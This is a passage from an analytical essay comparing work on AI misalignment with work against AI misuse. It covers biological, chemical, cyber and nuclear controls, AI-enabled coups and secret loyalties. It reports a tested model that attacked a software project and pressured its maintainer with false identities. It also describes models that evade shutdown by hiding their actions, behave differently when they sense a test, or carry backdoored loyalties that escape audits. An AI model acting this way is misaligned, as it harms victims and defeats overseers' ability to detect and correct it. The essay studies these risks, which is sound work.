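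The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem that month while testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model attacked a real software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. The model had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were switched off for the test, so the incident doesn't show how often the model would do this in ordinary use. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

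Both incidents fit the definition of misalignment, because the systems pursued aims that neither the developers nor the testers had intended. They also looked much like ordinary cybercrime from the victims' side. A company under attack needs to detect the intruder, shut it out and repair the damage, whether the intruder is a person or an AI system. Some of the people who defend against misuse are therefore also defending against misalignment, and none of the head counts includes this indirect effort.

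### Institutions that deal with misalignment

Outside evaluators now inspect AI companies for misalignment, but they depend heavily on those companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees, and compared these evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto the reports. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to work inside the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

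These arrangements give outsiders a chance to find failures that customers would miss. Unlike a bank examiner, who has legal powers, METR works with access that a company chose to grant. The organisations are also small. The four that work with OpenAI had 94 staff between them on McAleese's 2025 list. Those staff were already counted in the 1,100, so placing them inside companies makes their work more effective without adding many people to the field.

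More institutions may follow. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies plan to set up their own safety standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body could help companies share good methods, but they would be writing their own standards without government oversight.

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The suit shows that a government can use its existing lawyers and courts against a developer whose systems misbehave, without first creating an agency for misaligned AI.

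### Whether law can deter an AI system

Criminal law deters people partly by threatening their money or freedom. An AI system has neither, and courts cannot prosecute it because they do not treat it as a legal person. Being able to identify an act as wrong may not stop an AI system from doing it either. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its July scenario, telling the model that the target was a real person unconnected to the test did not make attacks less frequent. When asked separately, though, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful.

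A system with a goal usually has a reason to avoid being switched off, so threatening to switch it off might seem closer to a human punishment. But the system could also avoid being switched off by hiding what it has done or interfering with the switch, so the threat favours obedience only if people can reliably detect both. The threat is weaker still if hundreds of copies share the goal, because switching off one barely reduces the chance that the others will achieve it.

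Developers can change a system's behaviour more directly, by retraining it. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to real situations.

The law can reach developers much more easily. A company can lose money in court, and its managers can spend more on safeguards to avoid that. Liability could correct some of the incentives that lead companies to neglect hidden failures. In the earlier example, the developer expected to gain $800 million by releasing a dangerous system because it would pay only $20 billion of a possible $500 billion in damage. If a court could make it pay the full amount, the developer would expect to lose $4 billion from the release and would have good reason to wait.

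Few companies could pay $500 billion, however, and threatening to collect more than a company owns gives it no further reason to be careful. Lawsuits are also harder to use when someone has altered an open-weight model, because the original developer and the person who changed it may each blame the other. The greatest difficulty is that lawsuits come after the harm. California could sue OpenAI because the company, the victim and the courts were all still there after the attack. If a misaligned system permanently took control, nobody could enforce a judgment, so the law has to prevent that through inspections and rules about what companies may build or release.

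## What police, treaties and security services can do about AI misuse

Human attackers, unlike AI systems, have money and freedom to lose, and governments have spent decades building institutions to stop them. The case for working on misalignment rather than misuse depends on these institutions already working on AI misuse and either doing it well enough or adapting in time, which large budgets don't establish.

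Police, treaties and security services deny attackers the means of attack, detect plans, deter people by threatening punishment, find out who was responsible for attacks and limit the damage.

| Function | Biological attacks | Chemical attacks | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying means | DNA suppliers, export-control officials | Treaty inspectors, customs, chemical suppliers | Software companies, network operators |
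| Detecting plans | Police, intelligence services | Police, intelligence services | Intelligence services, security companies |
| Deterring | Courts, governments | Courts, governments | Courts, governments |
| Attributing | Forensic laboratories, UN investigators | Forensic laboratories, treaty inspectors | Security companies, intelligence services |
| Limiting damage | Health agencies, vaccine makers | Emergency services, hospitals | Cyber agencies, network operators |

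AI could weaken several of these functions at once, and the effects multiply. Suppose controls on materials stop half of would-be attackers and police catch half of the rest, so 25% get through. If AI halved the success rate of either, 37.5% would get through, and if it halved both, 56% would.

### Why controls on nuclear materials worked

Governments have had most success in denying people nuclear weapons, mainly because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be tracked. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and raising that share to weapons grade takes a large, expensive plant. Plutonium is made in reactors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors can weigh the material, seal the containers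 and come back to check that nothing is missing.

Secrecy about bomb design would not have been enough. In the 1960s the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in about three years, but could not have built the bomb without fissile material. Controls on that material did not stop determined governments such as North Korea's, but no terrorist group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon.

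An AI model is more like the physicists' design than like plutonium. Copying a model costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. Once a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, inspectors cannot count the copies or get them back. They also cannot take back what someone has learned from a model.

Governments can still control the physical things that an attack requires, such as a chemical ingredient or a piece of DNA. These controls work best against nuclear weapons, less well against chemical and biological weapons, and worst against cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer and a weakness in the target's system. Governments can also restrict the specialised chips used to train the largest models, although a finished model can run on far fewer.

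### Chemical and biological treaties

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has an inspectorate like the nuclear one, but smaller. The programme its members approved allows it to spend €82.9 million in 2026, including €33.2 million on verification, and to carry out 210 inspections of the chemical industry that year (OPCW, 2025). It plans 241 inspections in 2027. Thirty-two member states are behind with their payments.

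Nobody inspects laboratories to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the treaty "has no international organization to implement it". The unit has four staff, who organise meetings and help the 189 member states exchange information. Members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but they have never submitted more than 113 reports in one year.

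| Treaty body | Staff | Annual budget | Routine inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (nuclear) | About 2,500 | More than €400 million | Yes |
| OPCW (chemical) | About 500 | €82.9 million in 2026 | Yes |
| Biological Weapons Convention support unit | 4 | About $1.4 million in 2020, for the whole convention | No |

The last budget figure comes from Ord's *The Precipice*. Even if the convention's budget has doubled since then, the OPCW's is still roughly thirty times as large. Only part of the IAEA's budget pays for inspections, because it also covers work on nuclear power and medicine.

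Member states have struggled to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) reports that their annual meeting in December 2025 opened and closed on the same day because of procedural objections that Russia had also raised in the two previous years. A separate working group has been drafting recommendations, and its next session is scheduled for 7–11 December 2026 (UNODA, *Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2026).

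These are the group's last five working days before its mandate expires, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). By late August, 93.5% of the draft was at or near agreement. But Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that created the group, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

A deal would not immediately produce inspectors, because members were still negotiating what later discussions of verification might cover. It would probably not cost much. CBW Events' *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) gives an estimate of two to three times the treaty's current budget for the first phase, which would still be far below the OPCW's budget.

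Biological weapons have not become widespread in the past fifty years, though many people feared they would, and CBW Events gives the treaty much of the credit. But the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme after joining, and biological weapons may also have stayed rare because they are hard to make and can infect the attacker's own side. If the difficulty of making them was a major reason, the treaty's record is a weaker guide to a future in which AI makes them easier to produce.

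The size of a treaty body matters less for terrorism than for state weapons programmes, because terrorists will not declare their laboratories to inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member state to prevent people in its territory from making these weapons, so stopping terrorists depends largely on national laws and on the police and customs officers who enforce them.

AI also makes it harder to enforce rules that rely on lists. Urbina and colleagues, in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), changed a drug-design program to look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours it produced 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX and new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic. The chemical treaty bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, including new ones, but customs officers and suppliers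 mostly check for listed chemicals. The researchers did not make any of the new molecules, and an attacker would still need ingredients, equipment and the skill to handle them safely.

Lists of dangerous organisms have a similar problem, because someone could make a harmless organism deadly. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) therefore proposes watching for signs of weapons work in disease data, the environment, intelligence and medical facilities, as well as checking lists. This might reveal a large state programme, but it is less likely to reveal one person in a rented laboratory before an attack.

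### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most people who wanted to build a virus from its genetic sequence would have to buy the DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening is probably the closest thing biology has to a control on nuclear material, because it applies to a physical product from a fairly small number of suppliers. It applies regardless of what advice the customer has had from AI.

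American screening of synthetic DNA orders still rests on a voluntary framework from 2010. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), Edward You, who represented the FBI when officials wrote the framework, recalls that they wanted to know what people were ordering and why, but had more expertise on the orders and "did much less" about intent. In 2024 the government adopted a stronger rule that would have made federally funded researchers buy from companies that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace it.

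Britain's own screening guidance, issued in October 2024, is also voluntary. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, but they cannot take effect until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text.

If companies with 80% of the market voluntarily screen their orders, an attacker can look for a supplier among the rest. An attacker might also split a dangerous sequence between several companies, so that each sees only a short and apparently harmless piece. A law could make every supplier in a country screen, but someone would have to check that they did, and customers could still order from abroad or print DNA in their own laboratory.

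AI gives attackers another way around screening. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025), Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins so that their sequences looked different but might work the same way. Screening software missed many of them. The researchers worked with the software's makers on a fix, and afterwards the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to still work. Defenders could adapt here because researchers found the problem first and told them. The fix reached only suppliers who screen.

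### Detecting plans

Police and intelligence services detect plots by using informers, reading messages and noticing unusual purchases. They can fail even when a group leaves plenty of evidence. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo built a factory to make the nerve agent sarin, and in 1994 it killed several people with sarin in Matsumoto. Police had not stopped the cult nine months later, when it released sarin on the Tokyo underground and killed more than a dozen people.

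AI could make such plots harder to detect. Aum recruited trained scientists, any of whom might have talked to the police. If each helper has a 10% chance of informing, a plot with five helpers has a 41% chance that at least one will. A plotter who replaces four of them with an AI system reduces the chance to 10%. Police can use AI too, for example to search seized documents or find patterns in purchases, but they must first obtain the data, and they usually need a reason to look.

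AI also creates a new kind of evidence, because the company that runs a model can see what people ask it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found several people trying to use its models for biological research that might have harmful uses. It stopped them, strengthened its defences and, where appropriate, shared information with the authorities. David Stiefel of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues in NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that such cases show the risks "remain manageable".

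Anthropic's report is good evidence that some detection works. But the company can describe only the attempts it noticed, so we can't tell from its cases how many it missed. The cases also don't show that the police are dealing with misuse adequately, because Anthropic discovered the attempts and decided what to pass on. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with the developer. And since a vaccine researcher and a terrorist can ask the same biological question, investigators would often need to know much more about the person than they could learn from the question.

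### Deterring and attributing attacks

The threat of punishment deters attackers only if someone can identify them. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI took almost seven years to settle on Bruce Ivins, a researcher at an army laboratory, who died before prosecutors could charge him. The National Research Council later concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

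Investigators in that case could concentrate on the fairly small number of people who had both the skill and the material. If AI gives thousands more people the skill, the list of suspects grows. Investigators also sometimes recognise a group of hackers by its coding habits or its mistakes in English, and AI can help the group hide both. But AI may also help investigators compare large amounts of evidence, so attribution won't necessarily become harder overall.

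Chemical attacks are easier to attribute than biological ones, partly because the OPCW has laboratories and inspectors ready. Since 2018 it has had a team that can name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Members of the biological treaty can ask the UN Security Council to investigate a suspected violation, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto the request. The UN Secretary-General can also send experts to investigate an alleged attack, but the UN would have to assemble a team from a list of volunteers nominated by governments.

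Police often know who committed a cybercrime but can't arrest them. Many ransomware gangs work from Russia, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens. Police can seize a gang's servers instead, as they did with LockBit in February 2024, but LockBit was back online within a week. Deterrence is weaker still against attackers who expect to die or want to be famous, and these may be the people most willing to start a pandemic.

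### Limiting the damage

Chemical weapons do not spread from person to person, even if AI helps someone choose a more toxic chemical, so even a terrible attack stays within one area. Emergency services can evacuate that area, and hospitals have antidotes to nerve agents.

Once a pathogen is spreading among people, health agencies, hospitals and vaccine makers have to limit the damage. Their defences work whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and whether or not an attacker used AI. But the first widely authorised COVID-19 vaccines came about eleven months after the virus was sequenced, and the disease had killed more than a million people by then. AI may shorten vaccine design more than it shortens trials and manufacturing. Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air would help sooner, if governments paid for them before an outbreak.

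The same work often limits the damage from cyberattacks and denies attackers the means to carry them out. Software companies fix flaws, and the organisations that use the software install the fixes, require strong passwords and keep backups. A hospital that can restore its records from a backup has much less to fear from ransomware. A government cyber agency can warn thousands of organisations about the same flaw and help those under attack.

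### The GAO's assessment of cyber defence

GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November report by the US Congress's audit office, describes how AI helps both attackers and defenders. Attackers use it to write convincing fraudulent messages, make deepfakes and target attacks more accurately. AI agents increasingly carry out several stages of an attack with little human help.

Two cases from 2026 show how much attackers differ in skill. In February, an attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack, and broke into devices with stolen passwords. Ordinary precautions might have stopped the attacker, because the devices had weak passwords and did not require a second proof of identity. In June, a more sophisticated attacker used AI agents to search security research for new techniques, test malicious code against various security products and report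 which versions escaped detection. Basic precautions are a less complete defence against this kind of attack.

Defenders use AI to search code for flaws and to examine large amounts of network traffic quickly. But their AI tools can introduce new weaknesses, and many organisations lack staff who understand them. Experts who advised GAO also complained of inconsistent regulations and too little data sharing. GAO lists 16 options for policymakers, including better sharing of threat information, more AI training for security staff, human approval of important actions by AI tools, and backup methods for when those tools fail.

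GAO says the US government as a whole is "not operating at a pace commensurate with evolving cybersecurity threats", which directly challenges the premise that institutions handle misuse well enough. GAO's assessment does not show whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, though. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that there is no widely accepted way to measure what AI can do for either, but expects attackers to benefit more in the near term because AI speeds up the main stages of an attack and makes complicated flaws easier to exploit.

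In the long term, the balance could shift towards defenders, because a software company that uses AI to find and fix a flaw before release denies it to every attacker. But hospitals, water companies and small firms already use older software, which they may be slow to update. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. It also recommends that the government help decide which flaws to fix first and share guidance, which takes staff.

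### Shrinking capacity in Washington

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is supposed to do this work in the United States, but it has lost nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of its workforce, since Donald Trump returned to office (Greig 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). State and local officials and industry leaders complained to a senator that the agency was responding more slowly and providing less support. Members of Congress have asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate the effects.

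CISA's leaders are trying to rebuild the agency and plan to hire about 300 people. In September 2026, roughly 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them started, they would replace about a quarter of the staff who had left. But the president's 2027 budget proposed cutting nearly 900 more posts and more than $700 million.

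CISA has also been missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force. Experts said the task force could have trouble working with critical infrastructure operators without the agency (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

The US government's AI testing centre is much smaller than CISA. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). McAleese's 2025 count shows a similar gap in staff. Since then the American centre has lost staff, changed its name, gone without a permanent director and stopped publishing its research. Its officials have begun to report informally to the White House. Some critics worry that political pressure could alter or suppress their findings, while others think that being closer to the president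 could bring more money and attention.

Federal News Network's commentary *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (October 2026) argues that any collective effort on AI has to include rebuilding the government's expertise, starting now. The figures for CISA and the testing centre support this. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, had already found that advanced AI expertise was concentrated in a few companies while the government was "playing catch-up".

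These cuts are some evidence against expecting institutions to adapt in time, because some of the American agencies closest to the problem have recently lost staff. They don't show that American security institutions as a whole are becoming weaker, since the FBI, the intelligence agencies and the armed forces are far larger than CISA. They also aren't evidence about other countries.

### Defences outside the model

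Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more hopeful in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, where attackers try to do harm. A model can't detect whether an email it writes is for marketing or fraud, because the text may be identical. The danger is in a link or attachment that the attacker adds later. Email filters, web browsers and operating systems can examine those, and companies have spent decades improving these protections.

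Unlike safeguards inside a model, this approach works equally well against attackers who use open-weight models, stolen models or no AI at all. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to help defenders, as earlier programs that automatically search software for flaws did.

The argument for downstream defences is strongest for fraud and ordinary cybercrime, where an attack has to pass through systems that somebody maintains. It is weaker for biology. DNA screening is a downstream defence, but suppliers in the United States can legally ignore it, and once someone releases a pathogen, it doesn't have to pass through any filter. The remaining downstream defences are the ones used against any pandemic, and they would have to work quickly.

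Downstream defence also only partly supports the allocation claim. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, security staff, software companies and health agencies are better placed than AI researchers to prevent much of the harm, but they may not already be doing enough. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, and they want institutions to reform. Someone who accepts both claims should conclude that preventing misuse needs many more people, most of them outside machine learning.

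### When mass destruction becomes cheap

The philosopher Nick Bostrom is much more pessimistic about ordinary policing. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but there could be a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to release nuclear energy by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Almost anyone could then have destroyed a city, because nobody could have controlled access to such common materials.

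Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. At present, states can't reliably prevent every serious crime, countries can't reliably solve their shared problems, and people's motives vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they suffered greatly for it. These conditions are tolerable as long as only large organisations can kill millions.

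A simple calculation shows why policing that works today could then fail. Let N be the number of people able to carry out an attack, p the share of them who would try, and c the share of those whom police stop. The expected number of successful attackers is

N · p · (1 − c)

Suppose one person in 100,000 would attempt an attack if they could. If only 1,000 people could, the expected number of successful attackers is 0.01 even without police. If 100 million could, 1,000 people would try, and police who stopped 99% of them would still let ten through. Police would have to stop more than 99.9% to bring the expected number below one, and no police force comes close to that rate for any ordinary crime.

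Bostrom considers several responses, including slowing down dangerous technologies and monitoring everyone so closely that police could interrupt an attack in progress. In one version, everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI reviews the recordings. Bostrom recognises that a government could use such a system to make a tyranny permanent.

The hypothesis is conditional, and nobody has shown that AI will make mass destruction easy. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices completed the core laboratory tasks with or without AI, although models have improved since. Even if the knowledge became widespread, governments might need to control only one physical input to prevent an attack. For example, making a few hundred DNA suppliers screen their orders is much easier than watching eight billion people. Bostrom's hypothetical glass-and-metal bomb is frightening because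 it has no input that governments could control in this way.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view and Bostrom's are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem. Existing institutions can keep up with misuse when defenders have a chance to block each attack and society can recover from the ones they miss, but not when many people are able to attack, a single success kills millions and nobody controls the materials needed.

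### Which kinds of misuse the institutions can handle

Existing institutions are adequate against nuclear terrorism, and AI does little to change that, because terrorists would still need to obtain plutonium, which better advice can't supply. Institutions are probably also adequate to prevent a chemical catastrophe. Terrorists could still carry out a deadly chemical attack, as Aum Shinrikyo did, but its effects would be local, and the chemical weapons treaty has an inspectorate and lists of controlled chemicals that can be updated.

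Institutions handle cybercrime only well enough for society to survive it. Companies and governments fail to prevent many attacks and then repair the damage. An AI-assisted attack on power or water systems could be much worse, and CISA's staffing is a bad sign for the US response. But such an attack would be unlikely to cause a permanent catastrophe, and most of the people who could reduce the risk are those who run and repair the systems.

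Biological attacks are the main exception. The difficulty of the laboratory work probably protects people more than any institution does now, and AI could reduce it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, screening of DNA orders is voluntary in the United States, and police may have little warning of a person working alone. Misuse by a government is another exception, since the police and courts may take orders from that government.

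Others already work on misuse, but not well enough to address the kind of terrorism most likely to kill millions. That gap alone is not a reason for machine learning researchers to step in, because legislators could make DNA screening compulsory, and governments could pay for treaty inspectors and stocks of protective equipment, without any new discovery in machine learning.

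## Misuse by governments and by those who control AI companies

The claim that others are already in a position to handle misuse is weakest when the misuser is a head of government or the leader of an AI company. Police can stop a terrorist partly because the terrorist doesn't command them. But a head of government may appoint the police chief and direct the intelligence services, and the leader of an AI company could one day control systems that outmatch both the police and the intelligence services.

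### Three kinds of powerful misuser

A government can use AI against its own people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 employees, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and still needed informers to learn what people said in private. With AI, a government could monitor messages and cameras with a far smaller staff. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) compares the bad outcome to George Orwell's *1984*, but also describes a good one, in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and the politicians' past statements. In a country heading for the bad outcome, the police shouldn't be counted among the people working against misuse, because they carry out the surveillance and a larger police force makes it easier.

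A state can also use AI weapons against another state. National defence is not neglected, since armies, intelligence services and alliances exist to resist such attacks. But no police force has authority over states, and the veto limits what the UN Security Council can do. AI also allows attacks that are harder to notice. The forum post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that a state could gain a lot of leverage by subverting a widely used American model while the United States remained largely unaware. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), a company insider caught tampering with a model would face prosecution, while a foreign state would risk only diplomatic consequences and perhaps sanctions.

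Finally, company leaders or officials can use AI to seize power in their own country. This case overlaps with repression, because a president who cancels elections will probably also need to suppress protests. It deserves the closest attention here because such a seizure of power could be as permanent as a takeover by a misaligned system, and because institutions have had little practice preventing it.

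### How AI could make a coup easier

Someone who tries to seize power usually needs many people to cooperate. In December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers and police officers were slow to carry out their orders. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon announced it.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a leader seize power without many people's cooperation, even in established democracies. Most directly, robots and AI agents could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. If developers train these systems to obey one leader instead of the law, that leader no longer needs the consent of soldiers or officials. The automated force might not have to be large. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar,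 2025), a profile for 80,000 Hours, notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces not to intervene.

A forum post with the same main title, *Extreme power concentration*, explains why this matters. Political scientists often model a coup as a coordination game, in which each officer's choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Democracies protect themselves through widespread belief in the legitimate government, officials who can block decisions, and professional norms. These protections all depend on the plotter needing to win over many people, so they would do little to stop machines that obey the plotter.

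Secret loyalties are a second route to power. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says a model has a secret loyalty when someone has intentionally made it advance a particular person's or group's interests without disclosing this. A model with a narrow loyalty might take one planned action when triggered, for example by a code phrase, while a model with a broad loyalty would decide when and how to help. An army could buy robots that passed every security test and then took part in a coup. The loyalty could also spread to later models, because companies use their current models to help build them.

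*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers can already train simple secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that audits limited to a model's inputs and outputs miss them. It also describes a leading commercial model that consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This is much less serious than plotting a coup and may not have been planned, but it shows that a widely used model can favour one person.

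The third route is sole access to the strongest systems. The Manhattan Project had to recruit and manage a workforce that peaked at 130,000 people. A few people with exclusive use of a very capable model could instead set millions of copies to work on weapons, strategy, persuasion or hacking. If the copies also sped up AI research, a lead of a few months over other companies might become too large for anyone to close.

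Davidson has pointed out that an AI-enabled coup is nearly the same scenario as an AI takeover. The system would be as capable as a misaligned one that seizes power for itself, but it would seize power for the people in charge. Anyone who finds an AI takeover plausible therefore has reason to take such a coup seriously, unless they think solving alignment is very unlikely or that few people would order a coup.

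### Courts, elections, boards and rival states

A court can declare a seizure of power illegal, but it often takes months to rule and depends on officials to enforce the ruling. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar doubted whether checks and balances that evolved "to work at human speeds and human capability levels" would still work once leaders had vast AI workforces.

Elections can remove leaders who need votes, but Hadshar also described to 80,000 Hours a future in which elections continue, the candidate who offers the nicest material benefits wins, and a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes. This would not require a coup. Today's governments have a financial reason to keep citizens healthy and content, because citizens work and pay taxes, but that reason would disappear if AI companies supplied most of the revenue. Voters might use AI to understand what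 was happening, as Page hopes, though some would be asking models built by those companies.

A company's board can dismiss an executive but may not be able to enforce the decision. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The employees had this influence because the company couldn't operate without them. Employees who wanted to remove a dangerous leader would have much less influence at a company that had automated most of its research.

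The American government has nevertheless chosen to rely on company boards. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that AI executives and President Trump signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. The commitment leaves audits to these boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions.

A company's own government is probably a stronger check than its board, since it has an army and can see the company growing too powerful. This is the main reason *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) gives company leaders' routes to power a combined chance of only about 8%. If superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its operators intend, nonplus sees a roughly 23% chance that a group of two dozen people or fewer will control the future. Most of that risk involves a head of government.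 The two largest routes are an alliance between a democratic leader and a leading AI company, which makes the government the company's partner instead of a check on it, and an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI. These figures are largely one person's guesses, but the reasoning behind the ranking is sound, because a head of government already controls many of the institutions that a company leader would have to defeat.

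Rival states could arm themselves, impose sanctions or support the opposition, but only if they keep up technologically. A few companies control most of the resources they would need for that. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Emanuele Rossi, quoted in the news report *AI Emerges as New Factor in Western Alliance Strategy* (2026), observes that states keep control of military force but depend on technology that they often "neither develop nor own". Other countries would also be reluctant to intervene against a new regime that had inherited nuclear weapons.

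### How few people work on it

80,000 Hours ranks the use of AI to concentrate power alongside loss of control among the world's most pressing problems. Yet it knows of only a few dozen people trying to prevent extreme concentration of power through AI, and the forum post *Extreme power concentration* puts the number doing so full-time at perhaps a dozen. As of September 2025, the only public grant round that 80,000 Hours knew of was worth $4 million, although private funders offered more.

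Judged by neglectedness, one more researcher may therefore do more good by working on this form of misuse than on misalignment. If 40 people work on it and about 1,000 work on misalignment, one recruit increases the smaller group by 25 times as large a percentage. Even if misalignment were five times as large a problem and twice as tractable, the recruit would still do 2.5 times as much good by working against the concentration of power.

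However, the figure of 40 leaves out a lot of indirect effort. Judges, journalists, civil servants and academics work against concentrated power in general. Alignment researchers also study models with hidden goals, and *How do secret loyalties differ from other schemer* anticipates the objection that alignment researchers have already been working on this problem for a decade. If this indirect effort does as much as 400 full-time specialists would, the advantage falls from 25 to about 2.3. Misalignment would then be the better choice if it were three times as large a problem. Misalignment also has neglected parts, and comparing against those would be fairer.

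The small number of people working on this kind of misuse is a strong reason to consider working on it, but not a decisive one. It also undermines the claim that misuse as a whole has plenty of people working on it.

### Reasons to leave it to others

Many of the proposed remedies are political. Hadshar's list includes contracts that stop any one company or agency from gaining too much influence, protection for whistleblowers, wider access to the best models, and data centres in more democracies. Lawyers and officials are better placed than machine learning researchers to arrange most of these. Even the forum post, written from a technical perspective, says that policy will probably matter most. If nonplus is right that heads of government account for most of the risk, the case for political work is stronger.

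Nobody knows how tractable the problem is, because so few people have tried to solve it. Leaders can remove safeguards that get in their way. Some efforts could also backfire, for example by showing ambitious people how to stage a coup, or by weakening company executives only to strengthen the officials who oversee them. For now Hadshar advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly, although direct work is probably the best option for those well placed to help. The field is small partly because there are few jobs in it and few projects that anyone is confident would work.

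Preventing the concentration of power could also make other risks worse. A single developer with no rivals would have less reason to neglect safety, and fewer groups would have access to dangerous models. Hadshar thinks it is unclear whether concentration would increase or reduce the other risks on balance, because the struggle to become that single developer could make people reckless.

Others doubt that many people would attempt a coup. Mature democracies almost never have one, and most people with power would lose out if someone else seized control. Would-be rulers might also fear that the AI would turn on them. But small differences in willingness affect the overall risk. If 30 people have the opportunity over the coming decades and each has a 2% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 45%. If each has a 0.2% chance, it is about 6%. Nobody can measure such probabilities,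 but people who reach the top of a government or a large company have usually wanted power more than most.

Fear of betrayal by the AI would deter only cautious people from attempting a coup. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* warns that anyone who went ahead would have to trust the AI to seize power on their behalf and couldn't easily use people to control it, which would give a misaligned system an ideal opportunity to seize power for itself.

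### Work for technical researchers

Even if the problem is mainly political, part of it needs people who can train and examine models. Their tasks include:

- auditing models for hidden loyalties
- protecting training data and code from tampering
- training models to follow the law, even when their operator orders otherwise
- testing the written rules for a model's behaviour, to make sure they rule out helping with a seizure of power
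- building systems that require several people to approve a consequential action
- giving models different allegiances, so that they can check one another

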